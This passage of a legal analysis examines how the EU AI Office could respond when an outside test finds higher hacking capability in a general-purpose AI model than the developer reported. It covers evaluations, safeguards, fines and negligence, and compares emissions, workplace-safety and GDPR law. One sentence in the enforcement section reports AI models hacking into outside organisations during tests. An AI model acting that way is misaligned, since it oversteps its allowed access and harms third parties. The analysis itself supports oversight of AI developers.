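The university might do better to approach the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, and one well-documented test could provide that. The risk must be concrete and identifiable, so a general worry that models are getting better at hacking would not qualify. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members, at least 31, to issue an alert. After an alert, the Commission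 "may" use its powers but does not have to.

The panel can also issue an alert if it suspects that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A later test could therefore help correct a classification that was based on weak results.

### From questions to an official evaluation

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

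The European Commission does not need to suspect a breach to make a formal information request. Under *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. With the 62, it could ask more specific questions, such as why the developer allowed only one attempt at each exercise, which tools the developer had considered, and whether it had tried fine-tuning.

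The next step is for the AI Office to consult the AI Board and then test the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes two triggers for this, insufficient information or an alert from the scientific panel. But under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, so a convincing result from the university could be enough without one.

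Official evaluators can get much deeper access than most outsiders. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations and proceedings, they can be given access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, at any level available to the provider's employees. With the weights, evaluators could fine-tune the model. The provider must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging, which would stop it from learning what the evaluators had tried.

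The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider their links with providers, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object. The listed criteria do not exclude the university group, but a different team would be a better check on its result.

### Can the Commission request safeguards without finding a breach?

Regulators can require measures to reduce a systemic risk without showing a breach of Article 55. The European Commission's text of Article 93(1) covers three kinds of measure. Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. Point (b) covers measures to reduce a systemic risk and depends on the concern that an official evaluation has raised. Point (b) does not mention a breach, intent or negligence. If lawmakers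 had wanted these measures to depend on a breach of Article 55, they could have added that article to point (a).

A developer could counter that the Commission must find that someone broke a duty before using these measures. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through measures that include reducing identified systemic risks, so the measures would be a way to enforce the duties. This argument is weak because the recital itself refers to an identified risk, and a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks.

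Neither the Code nor a presumption of conformity can therefore block a request under point (b). Lawmakers would have to amend Article 93 to change that. Following the Code could still help the developer indirectly. If it had already prepared strong safeguards for a model above its danger level, an official evaluation might confirm the result of 62 and still raise little concern.

Point (b) also requires the concern to come from an evaluation under Article 92, so the university's result of 62 cannot by itself support a request for safeguards. If official evaluators got only 35 with better access and more time, the Commission would struggle to justify such a request. If they got 60, it could rely on its own result and would no longer need the university's.

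Point (c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, sets no condition beyond the general words "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would let the Commission request a withdrawal because of the university's test alone. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary if it had not examined the model or considered milder measures. A recall may also achieve little if the developer has published the weights, because people can keep the copies they have downloaded.

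Many cases may end in binding commitments. For example, the developer might offer to give only vetted customers access to the model's hacking abilities. The Commission could then make that promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings to fine the developer.

However, the Commission can order urgent interim measures only if a breach is likely. When it consulted on a draft of the procedural rules, CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, objected in its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) that EU law gave the Commission such powers only over AI systems, not over the models behind them. It argued that an implementing regulation cannot add new powers. The Commission kept the provision, so a developer that received an interim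 order could raise this objection in court.

### What makes a contrary result convincing

The AI Act does not list criteria for judging an outside test. The phrase "serious and substantiated" rules out speculation. EU courts apply a similar limit in health cases, where authorities may act despite scientific uncertainty but not on a purely hypothetical risk. In technical disputes, the courts also check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. A good test that contradicts the developer's results would meet the same standards.

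The university first has to show that it tested the same model as the developer. An online service may update a model under the same name or send some prompts to a different one, so the university should record the exact version and the dates of its tests. If the developer disputes that the models were the same, the Commission can ask for access to both versions.

The group should also keep its prompts, tools, transcripts and failed set-ups. Suppose it tried 200 set-ups with ten attempts each, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt worked. The model would then have had 2,000 attempts at each exercise. An attacker could do the same, but it would cost much more than making ten attempts. If the group instead picked the set-up that did best on these 100 exercises, it should test that set-up on new exercises to check that the result was not just luck.

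How much chance matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the 100 exercises are a random sample of a wider range of hacking problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 62 runs from about 52% to 72%, entirely above the danger level of 50%. A score of 53 would be inconclusive, because its interval of about 43% to 63% includes the danger level. If the danger level refers only to these 100 exercises, the group needs to repeat the test a few times to see how much the score varies. Someone should also check the grading, although 13 of the 62 solutions would have to be wrong to bring the score below 50.

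The test must use resources that people who might misuse the model could realistically have. Almost anyone could make ten attempts with free software, but a month of work by specialists with millions of euros of computing time would be relevant mainly to attacks by states or large criminal groups. A test that relies on fine-tuning counts for more if the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, because otherwise attackers would first have to steal the model.

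Finally, the task has to measure the danger. The developer chose the exercises, so it can hardly dismiss them as meaningless after a bad result. It could more plausibly argue that it set the danger level at 50 solved exercises with one attempt at each, and that solving 50 with ten attempts at each indicates less danger. Whether this argument holds depends on how the developer arrived at 50. If it had found that people who could solve 50 exercises could break into company networks, the extra attempts would not make the result less worrying, since attackers can retry too. If it had compared the model with human experts who had one attempt at each exercise, someone would have to repeat the comparison with ten attempts.

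### What the developer should have found at the time

The later result of 62 is evidence of what the model can do now. To judge the original evaluation, the Commission needs to know what a competent tester could have found before the release. One way to find out is to rerun the test using only the methods available then.

If the rerun gave 55, the developer had missed a dangerous capability that methods known at the time could have revealed. If it gave 41, those methods would account for 11 of the 32 additional solutions, and methods invented later would account for the other 21. A competent test would still have put the model below the danger level of 50. But the developer would also have had to multiply the score by a safety margin, and any margin above about 1.22 would have raised 41 above 50.

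In such a rerun, testers who already know which old technique works will choose it immediately, whereas the developer may have had dozens to choose from and a limited budget. A score of 55 would therefore show that the result was achievable, but not that every competent team would have achieved it. The Commission would also need to look at papers from the period, what other developers did with similar models, and the developer's own logs.

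An official evaluation of systemic risk can use the newest methods because the aim is to find out how dangerous the model is today, but an evaluation of compliance has to judge the developer by the methods available when it ran its test. The Commission would repeat Latvia's mistake in the lawnmower case if it treated the 62 as proof that the 2025 test was bad.

Conversely, if the developer has since replaced the model or added strong safeguards, there may be no danger left to reduce, but the developer's original evaluation could still have been a breach.

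### Who must prove what, and when the developer can reply

The Commission will probably have to prove a breach before it can fine the developer. To request safeguards, it has to substantiate its concern but does not have to prove that an attack will happen. Suppose official evaluators got scores between 45 and 60, depending on the set-up. That range could justify new safeguards but still be too uncertain to prove that the developer had tested badly.

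The developer has a right to reply before the Commission takes a measure. Prighter's *Article 94* extends to model providers the procedural rights in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft rules on interim measures contained no right to be heard. The final rules contain none either, but Article 94 should provide it.

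Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under strict conditions, so they could check the transcripts behind the 62. A university that volunteers its data agrees to this access, although in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents whose disclosure would do too much harm.

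A test can still lead to a fine years after a model's release. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. If the developer completed its evaluation in October 2025, the period would run until October 2030. A formal information request about that evaluation in August 2026 would restart the five years, but the Commission would normally have to impose any fine by October 2035. By then, it could be very hard to establish what counted as state-of-the-art elicitation in 2025.

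### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission took its first formal step, sending requests for information, three weeks after its enforcement powers began to apply. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Two days after the first requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

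The requests followed several incidents in which AI models hacked into outside organisations during tests. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

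*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reported that legal experts disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend to such incidents. As far as the public record shows, none of these requests began with an outside test that contradicted a developer's capability result, and no regulator has tried to use a score like the 62 to justify a corrective measure.

The enforcement steps reported up to early December 2026 were all requests for information. The Commission could already be conducting an official evaluation of a model, since Article 92 does not require it to announce one.

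The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission has since announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. His tasks include supporting model testing and evaluation. The unit has about as many staff as there were companies that received requests in August, so the Office cannot test every model in depth and will probably have to use outside results to decide which models to examine first.

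## When could a developer that followed the Code be fined?

The Commission is unlikely to fine a developer that followed the Code just because someone else later found a capability its tests had missed. Article 101 allows fines only for the developer's own intentional or negligent conduct. A signatory is more likely to be fined for leaving a known method unused, reacting slowly to the later result, or keeping bad results out of its report.

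### What Article 101 allows

Under the European Commission's current text of the article, the Commission may fine a provider that:

- infringed the "relevant provisions" of the Act, such as the duties in Article 55;
- failed to answer a formal request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
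- did not give the Commission access to a model for an official evaluation.

Departing from the Code is not on this list, so by itself it cannot lead to a fine. The Commission may also choose not to fine. Under Recital 169, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, fines are only one way of enforcing the duties.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Article 101 has no lower cap for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

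The "preceding" year is probably the one before the Commission's decision, as in EU competition law. This could greatly raise the cap for a fast-growing AI company. If its turnover rose from €5 billion in the year of the test to €20 billion in the year before the decision, the cap would be €600 million rather than €150 million.

It is less clear whose turnover counts. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the caps on fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depend on the turnover of the whole "undertaking". An undertaking is an economic unit that can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. But the GDPR refers expressly to undertakings, whereas Article 101 mentions only the provider. If an AI lab with a turnover of €1 billion belongs to a group with €100 billion, the cap would be €30 million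 if only the lab's turnover counts and €3 billion if the whole group's does. The Commission could argue for using the group's turnover because fines under both laws must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Court relied partly on those words.

When setting a fine within the cap, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but Article 101 contains no formula. The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. No fine under Article 101 had become public by early December, so there are no past cases to compare. Uuk describes an open letter from November that urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines.

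### When is a wrong test negligent?

The AI Act does not define negligence, and no court has yet applied the word to a model evaluation. The best guide is EU court decisions on fines in other fields.

Deutsche Wohnen is a Berlin property company that held about 163,000 homes through its subsidiaries. In 2017 the city's data protection authority told the company that it lacked clear safeguards for deleting tenants' personal data it no longer needed, and asked it to erase the files by the end of the year. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and in March 2019 it was still preparing to move the data to a new system. The authority fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional infringement. A Berlin appeal court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a fine under the GDPR required fault.

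The Court answered that it did. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) reports that the Court gave the same answer in a second case that day. A company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not know it was breaking the law. Management need not have known about the conduct, and the authority does not have to identify the individual responsible.

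Much of this should apply to the AI Act. Article 101 expressly states the fault requirement that the Court had to infer from the GDPR. The Court also took its test from competition law, where the Commission itself imposes fines, as it does under the AI Act. A developer would therefore gain little by proving that its board never saw the test logs, or that its lawyers had considered one attempt per task sufficient. In *Schenker*, one of the competition cases the Court cited, Austrian freight companies had relied on a law firm's advice and a national authority's decision. The Court held that neither exempted them from a fine.

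The test is harder to apply to a technical mistake. Members of a cartel know what they agreed, and Deutsche Wohnen knew that it was keeping the files. A developer knows how it tested its model, but it may not know that a better way existed. The Commission would probably ask whether a competent developer of such models could have been unaware that its testing fell short of the state of the art. EU courts expect professionals to take special care in their own field, so a large AI company would struggle to argue that it didn't know about a method its competitors had publicly described. The answer would be less clear if the method had appeared only in an obscure paper published without code. Since the Code sets the state of the art above what most developers do, a developer could fall below it without this being obvious to anyone. The Commission might then find an infringement but no negligence.

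Following the Code helps a developer more on this point than on most others. Because the European Commission has judged the Code adequate, a developer that does what it prescribes has good reason to believe it is acting lawfully. *Schenker* does not defeat this argument, because the Austrian authority had no power to rule that conduct complied with EU competition law. The Commission, by contrast, both assessed the Code and imposes the fines. But only a developer that actually did what the Code requires can rely on this argument.

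A company that did not sign the Code cannot make this argument and may produce evidence against itself. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says it expects non-signatories to explain how their measures ensure compliance, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code. If the analysis showed that the company's elicitation was weaker than the Code requires, and the company neither improved it nor justified the difference, it could not easily claim later that it had not known.

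### Can a broken commitment increase the fine?

Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine, but the guidelines describe the rule differently.

| | Article 101 | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission consider the commitments? | Yes | It "may" |
| Which commitments count? | Those the provider made | Those it implemented in line with the Code |
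| What effect do they have? | Not stated | They can reduce the fine |

The Act prevails over the guidelines, so the Commission cannot ignore a signatory's commitments, but it can consider a commitment that the developer did not keep and give it no weight. The published paragraph on fines covers only commitments that the provider has implemented, although PYMNTS quotes the guidelines as allowing the AI Office to "favourably take into account commitments made in the Code of Practice", which could suggest that signing is enough to earn a reduction.

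It is unclear whether breaking a commitment can also increase the fine. The guidelines mention only reductions, and the Commission maintains that the Code imposes no obligations. If broken commitments raised fines, a signatory could pay more than a non-signatory such as Meta for the same careless test, which would give developers a good reason not to sign.

However, Article 101 does not say that commitments made in a code can only reduce a fine. The sentence that covers them also covers commitments that a provider offers under Article 93 and the Commission makes binding, and breaking one of those would surely count against the provider. Signatories also receive more trust and lighter supervision in return for their promises. The GDPR similarly treats adherence to a code as a factor in fines without saying that it can only reduce them.

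Suppose the Commission would fine a non-signatory €40 million for a weak evaluation. A signatory that had kept its other commitments on testing might pay €30 million for the same failure, and one that had largely ignored them would probably pay the full €40 million. Raising a signatory's fine to €50 million because it had signed the Code would be open to challenge. If the signatory had hidden the failure from the AI Office, the Commission could justify a higher fine by the gravity of the infringement, without relying on the breach of the Code.

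A broken commitment can also count against a signatory before the Commission sets the amount of a fine. A company that promised to minimise the risk of under-elicitation cannot easily argue that it did not know it was supposed to do so. The commitment is therefore evidence of fault, even if it does not increase the fine.

### Is an honest but wrong result "incorrect" information?

The Commission could also try to fine a developer for what it reported, since supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" is a separate ground under Article 101(1)(b). The outcome would depend first on what the developer wrote. A statement that the model solved 20% of the tasks with one attempt at each remains true after someone else reaches 55%, but a statement that the model *cannot* solve more than 40% would have been wrong from the start. A statement that the developer considers the risk acceptable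 is a judgement, which would be misleading if the developer did not believe it or had concealed facts that undermined it.

A developer can be fined for an incorrect statement only if it made the statement intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested carefully and reported its results honestly would not meet that condition. One that copied the wrong figure from a spreadsheet might have been negligent, even if the test was excellent.

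In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under the EU's merger rules, which penalise incorrect or misleading information in similar terms. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The Commission found that this was technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it. A company can therefore be fined for wrongly denying a technical capability, but a developer whose staff did not know their model could do better would be in a much stronger position than Facebook.

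It is also uncertain whether Article 101(1)(b) covers a Model Report that a signatory sends under the Code. The words "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" could apply to anything a provider tells the Commission, or only to its answers to formal requests. The narrower reading is more convincing. The European Commission's text of Article 91 requires a formal request to warn the provider of the fines for supplying such information, but a signatory that submits a Model Report on its own initiative gets no warning. EU courts also tend to interpret penalties narrowly when the wording is unclear.

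The Commission can avoid this problem by formally requesting the documentation the developer drew up under Article 55. If the developer replies with its Model Report, Article 101(1)(b) clearly applies because the report is part of the reply. The developer remains fully responsible for the reply's accuracy even if its lawyers send it.

A reply that was correct and complete in January does not become an infringement because someone gets a higher score in June. But if the Commission asks again in July and the developer sends the same answer without mentioning the new score, that reply could be incomplete or misleading.

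### An invented case with four variants

The following case is invented. A signatory with a turnover of €20 billion tests its model on a set of cyberattack tasks, for which it has set a danger level of 40%. The model solves 20%. The developer adds a safety margin of 10 percentage points, for a total of 30%, and releases the model on 1 October 2026. On 1 June 2027, an outside group reports that the same model solved 55% of the same tasks. Official evaluators later confirm the result.

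| Variant | Infringement | Fault | Corrective measures | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The better method was public before release, but the developer did not use it | Likely | Negligence likely | Likely | Likely |
| 2. The better method appeared after release | Unlikely for the test, possible for the margin | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| 3. The developer learned of the 55% and did nothing for four months | Likely for part of that time | Very likely | Likely, perhaps urgently | Likely |
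| 4. The developer left unfavourable runs out of its report | Very likely | Very likely, probably intent | Likely, perhaps urgently | Very likely, and probably the highest |

The Commission could request similar safeguards in all four variants, because the model is equally dangerous in each. Urgent interim measures require a likely breach, so they would be hard to justify in the second variant.

**The method was public before release.** Suppose researchers published the better method with its code in May 2026, and two competitors described using it before October. The developer's evaluation would probably have fallen below the state of the art, and a company of its size would almost certainly have known about the method. The Code would not reduce the fine much, because the developer would have broken the commitment that mattered most.

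A rerun with the methods available in October 2026 would show how serious the infringement was. If the model scored 48%, the developer had released a model above its own danger level of 40%. If it scored 27%, the omission did not affect the decision to release, because adding the 10-point margin gives 37%, which is still below that level.

The main uncertainty is how well known a method must be before ignoring it counts as negligent. The case against the developer would be much weaker if the method had appeared ten days before release, or if the developer had chosen another method that it reasonably expected to work as well. If outside evaluators had also missed the method, the developer could cite the European Commission's plan, set out in its guidelines, to take into account that outside evaluation is still developing and its methods may be inconsistent. If staff had advised against the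 method in an internal email because it might push the score above 40%, the failure to use it would be intentional rather than negligent.

**The method appeared after release.** If researchers first published it in April 2027, the developer could not have used it in its original test. The Commission would probably look instead at the margin that Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code for such cases, and a margin of 10 points was small for a hacking test.

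If the test consisted of 100 tasks drawn at random from a wider range of problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 20% would run from about 13% to 29%, so chance alone could account for nine of the margin's ten points. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would end at about 23%, leaving seven points for everything else. Even that looks thin, since better methods had tripled one hacking score in *Project Naptime*. The developer could defend the margin more easily with evidence that later methods had raised its earlier models' scores by less than half.

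An inadequate margin could breach the duty to assess risks, but negligence would be difficult to prove because the Code does not specify how large the margin must be. The developer could also point out that the AI Office had received a Model Report describing the margin and had not objected. The lack of an objection would not amount to approval, but it would make it harder to argue that the developer must have known that 10 points was too little. The Commission would therefore probably not impose a fine unless the developer later refused to adopt a requested safeguard.

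The publication date matters in this variant too. If the method had appeared in November 2026, the developer would have had about seven months to retest its model before anyone reported the 55%. The Code's duty to update a Model Report can apply as soon as evaluation methods materially improve, so the developer might already have been too slow to act.

**The developer did nothing for four months.** If the outside group emailed its result to the developer on 1 June and the developer had not checked it by 1 October, that inaction could breach the duty to assess and mitigate risks, even if the original test and margin were sound.

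The breach would cover only part of the four months, because the developer was entitled to some time to check the result. The unlawful delay lasted three months if one month was reasonable for a full reassessment, but only one month if three were reasonable. The main uncertainty is when the breach began, because neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a fixed deadline.

Fault would be easier to prove than in the first two variants because, as in *Deutsche Wohnen*, someone had told the company about the problem. The warning in that case came from an authority, however, and a developer might reply that it receives dozens of doubtful claims every week. It would still have to show that it at least looked at this one. If the email had reached only an engineer, the developer would probably still be at fault, because fault does not require management to have known. The developer could cite the Code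 to defend its original test, but not the delay.

**The developer left out unfavourable runs.** Suppose that before release the developer had also tested a fine-tuned version of the model, which solved 38% of the tasks, but reported only the 20% result. Adding the 10-point margin to the omitted result gives 48%, so the developer's own rule would have prevented release without further safeguards. This would be a serious infringement even if the outside group had never tested the model. The Code requires a Model Report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and a developer that bases its decision on the more convenient of two results has not properly assessed those risks.

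If staff omitted the run because of its score, they acted intentionally. The developer might instead have had a technical reason for omitting it, such as test answers leaking into the fine-tuning data. In that case, it should have reported the run and explained why it did not count. An accidental omission could still be negligent.

If the developer had sent the same report in answer to a formal request, the Commission could also charge it with supplying incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 does not specify whether the two infringements would share one cap of €600 million or have one each. Proportionality should still prevent the Commission from punishing the same omission twice. The Code would probably not reduce the fine, because the developer had used a report under the Code to mislead the AI Office.

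If the developer in the first variant had released its model in October 2025, it could invoke the AI Office's first-year promise of leniency towards signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission writes that the Office "will not" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments, but its general FAQ uses the weaker "will not necessarily". Both versions assume good faith, so a developer that had hidden the run with 38% could not rely on either.

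## How do other laws treat compliance with a code when later evidence contradicts it?

None of the five laws compared here treats following a code or test method as final proof that a company obeyed the law, although California and Texas each have a narrow rule that comes close. The US Clean Air Act prescribes tests for measuring emissions, Britain's workplace safety law and the EU's GDPR give official codes a role in enforcement, and the California and Texas laws regulate AI itself.

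| Law | What does adherence prove? | Can later evidence defeat it? | Does it reduce the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act, with the 1997 rule on evidence | A passed test is usually the best evidence of emissions while the test ran | Yes, if the evidence shows what the official test would have found | Possibly, as a sign of good faith |
| British approved codes | Nothing automatically, but the regulator treats it as enough on the points the code covers | Yes | Usually, because the company is less to blame |
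| GDPR codes of conduct | It is one element in showing compliance | Yes | It can, but breaking the code can increase the fine |
| California's SB 53 | That the developer kept its own published promises | Yes, but a statement that was honest and reasonable stays lawful | The law sets no reduction, and the penalty depends on severity |
| Texas's AI law | Nothing by itself, but it is a condition of one defence | Only by showing that the defence does not apply | The defence removes the penalty altogether |

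### When an emissions monitor contradicts a passed test

Under the Clean Air Act, US regulators limit how much pollution a factory or power plant may emit and prescribe an official "reference test" for measuring emissions against each limit. Companies used to argue that only the reference test could prove a violation, and in 1984 a federal court in California agreed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had offered expert testimony about the density of smoke from a Kaiser Steel plant. The reference test required a trained observer to watch the plume, so the court held that the EPA could prove violations only for days when an observer had done so.

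EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) explains that this left large gaps. A plant typically had a reference test once every five years. The test could cost up to $100,000 and take a week or more. Companies usually scheduled and ran it themselves, so they could adjust their equipment beforehand and get a better result than on a normal day. Congress overruled the Kaiser Steel decision in 1990. In February 1997, EPA changed its regulations so that any credible evidence can prove or disprove a violation, provided it bears on whether the plant would have passed the reference test. Companies can also use such evidence to defend themselves.

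Suppose a plant is allowed to emit 100 kg of dust an hour. It passes its reference test in March with 80 kg, and in July a monitor in the chimney records 130 kg. The March result is still good evidence about March, but the monitor's reading can now prove a violation in July. Its readings don't have to be taken under every condition of the official test. For example, an observer who judges smoke by eye needs the sun at a certain angle, but a smoke monitor has its own calibrated lamp, so nobody has to prove that the sun was shining.

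Industry groups objected that the rule denied companies fair warning, because a company could not know what evidence might appear against it. EPA replied that companies are entitled to notice of the limit, not of the evidence, and that judges decide what is credible in every other kind of lawsuit. It also expected most of the evidence to come from the companies' own monitors. Industry groups also feared lawsuits over trivial violations. EPA answered that it concentrated on serious cases and knew of no increase in citizens' lawsuits in the five states that had already adopted such a rule.

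Their main objection was that a limit's strictness depends on the test used to enforce it. The agency had set each limit after checking, with a particular test, that well-run plants could meet it. If it enforced the limit with a more sensitive test, or with one that ran all year instead of for a few days, more plants would fail and the limit would in effect be stricter. The agency replied that the limits had always applied continuously unless a regulation specified otherwise. It added that the official test would remain the benchmark, because other evidence counted only as far as it showed what that test would have found.

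The industry groups took this argument to the federal appeals court in Washington, which dismissed their challenge as premature in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1998). There were about 130 reference tests and no closed list of credible evidence, so the judges could not tell in the abstract whether the rule would make any limit stricter. They also called the requirement that evidence be "related" to the official test "highly abstruse". A company can still raise the objection as a defence when the agency tries to penalise it. Howard, Guerrero and Ohta's *Test Methods Matter* describes courts as recognising the rule but limiting its reach.

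Even before 1997, some courts had accepted such evidence. In a 1995 case about a Colorado power plant, a federal court allowed the environmental group Sierra Club to rely on data from smoke monitors. The plant had exceeded its smoke limits more than 19,000 times, and the case was settled for a multi-million-dollar penalty and new pollution controls.

A company that does all the monitoring its permit requires can still be penalized for its emissions. Some permits contain a "shield" that protects the company from the charge that it monitored too little, but not from penalties for emissions, even if the required monitoring failed to detect them. When a court sets the penalty, it must consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply, so a record of properly conducted tests may reduce the amount.

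The industry's main objection is much stronger when applied to AI, because the university's test measured something different from the developer's, whereas the observer and the monitor both measure the density of the same smoke. Under the 1997 rule, the question would be what the prescribed test would have found. If that test allowed one attempt, it would still have found 30, and the university's 62 would not prove a violation. The 62 would prove one only if the law limited the most a model can do by any realistic method, the way it limits emissions.

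A limit of 100 kg stays the same until a regulator changes it, but Article 55 of the AI Act sets no such limit, and the state of the art in testing keeps changing. The American rule would therefore be most useful against a developer that ran its own test badly. If the developer's logs showed that a software fault had cut off 25 exercises that the model was about to solve, the logs would be credible evidence that the test would otherwise have given a result of about 55, even if nobody could rerun it.

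EPA's approach to contrary information applies more directly to AI. Companies with a permit must regularly certify that they comply. Industry groups complained that they would have to search all their files before signing. EPA answered that companies had no duty to look for every possible document but could not ignore obvious evidence of a violation. A regulator could reasonably hold an AI developer to the same standard when someone emails the developer a documented score of 62.

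### British codes help the prosecutor more than the employer

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* imposes broad duties on employers, and the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, approves codes of practice that explain how to meet them. Under section 17, departing from a code is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that an employer departed from a relevant provision, the court must treat the corresponding part of the offence as proved unless the employer shows that it met the legal duty in another way.

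If a code calls for monthly checks of a machine's guard and a factory checks it once a year, the court will presume that the checks were inadequate. The factory can still win by proving, for instance, that a sensor stops the machine whenever the guard moves.

Section 17 contains no matching presumption for an employer that followed the code. The regulator partly makes up for this with a standard notice in its codes, assuring employers that following the code is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers. This assurance is the regulator's view and does not bind a court, so its legal force is similar to that of the European Commission's opinion that the EU Code is adequate.

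The wording of the duty determines how much an employer needs this assurance. According to HSE, the regulator, "shall" in a safety law creates an absolute obligation, so it is no defence that compliance was difficult or even impossible. But the main duties to workers and the public require safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the prosecution has to prove only that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, and having followed an approved code is good evidence of that.

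British courts have also considered test results that arrive after the regulator has acted. In 2013 an inspector found corroded stairways on one of Chevron's North Sea platforms and banned their use. Chevron later removed the metalwork and had it tested, and it passed the strength test in the relevant British Standard. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a tribunal could consider those tests when deciding whether to cancel the ban, even though the inspector could not have known of them. The tribunal had to decide whether the stairs had been dangerous on the day of the inspection, and the later tests were evidence of their condition that day.

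By the same reasoning, a later score of 62 would be good evidence for a safety measure on an AI model, but weaker evidence that the developer was to blame.

Following a code usually reduces the penalty, although no rule guarantees it. Under the sentencing guideline for England and Wales that took effect in 2016, a company has high culpability if it ignored recognised industry standards and low culpability if it made significant but inadequate efforts to deal with the risk. For a large company and the most serious category of harm, the guideline's starting point for the fine was £2.4 million at high culpability and £300,000 at low.

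A rule like section 17 would make some AI cases much easier for a regulator. If a code required ten attempts at each exercise and the developer allowed one, the developer would have to prove that its testing was still good enough. The AI Act has no such rule for signatories or anyone else. The section 17 presumption helps a regulator most when the code is specific, as with a monthly check. It would help less under the EU Code's general requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation, because a regulator that had proved a departure would already have proved most of its case.

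### GDPR codes and the size of a fine

Under the GDPR, trade associations can write codes of conduct for handling personal data, and a data protection authority can approve them. An accredited independent body usually monitors whether members follow the code. Under Article 24(3), in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, a company can use adherence as an element in demonstrating compliance, so an authority can weigh it against everything else it knows, much as the Commission can under the AI Act.

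In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a data theft does not by itself show that the security of the organisation holding the data was inadequate. The case arose after hackers took the data of millions of people from the Bulgarian tax authority in 2019. A court has to examine the security measures themselves, and the organisation has to prove that they were appropriate. The case was a claim for compensation, but the Court was interpreting the general security duty, which data protection authorities also enforce. By the same logic, a score of 62 would not be enough to prove that a developer had tested badly, but the developer would have to explain why its testing was adequate.

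Adherence to a code can also affect the fine. Article 83(2), reproduced by the Hungarian data protection blog Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2017), lists adherence to approved codes among the factors to consider. In its *Guidelines on the application and setting of administrative fines* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, accepted that the body in charge of a code may already have dealt with a member firmly enough to make a further penalty unnecessary. It added that breaking a code could reveal negligence or intent. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), later advised that adherence may count in a company's favour, and that a breach of the code may count against it if directly relevant to the infringement.

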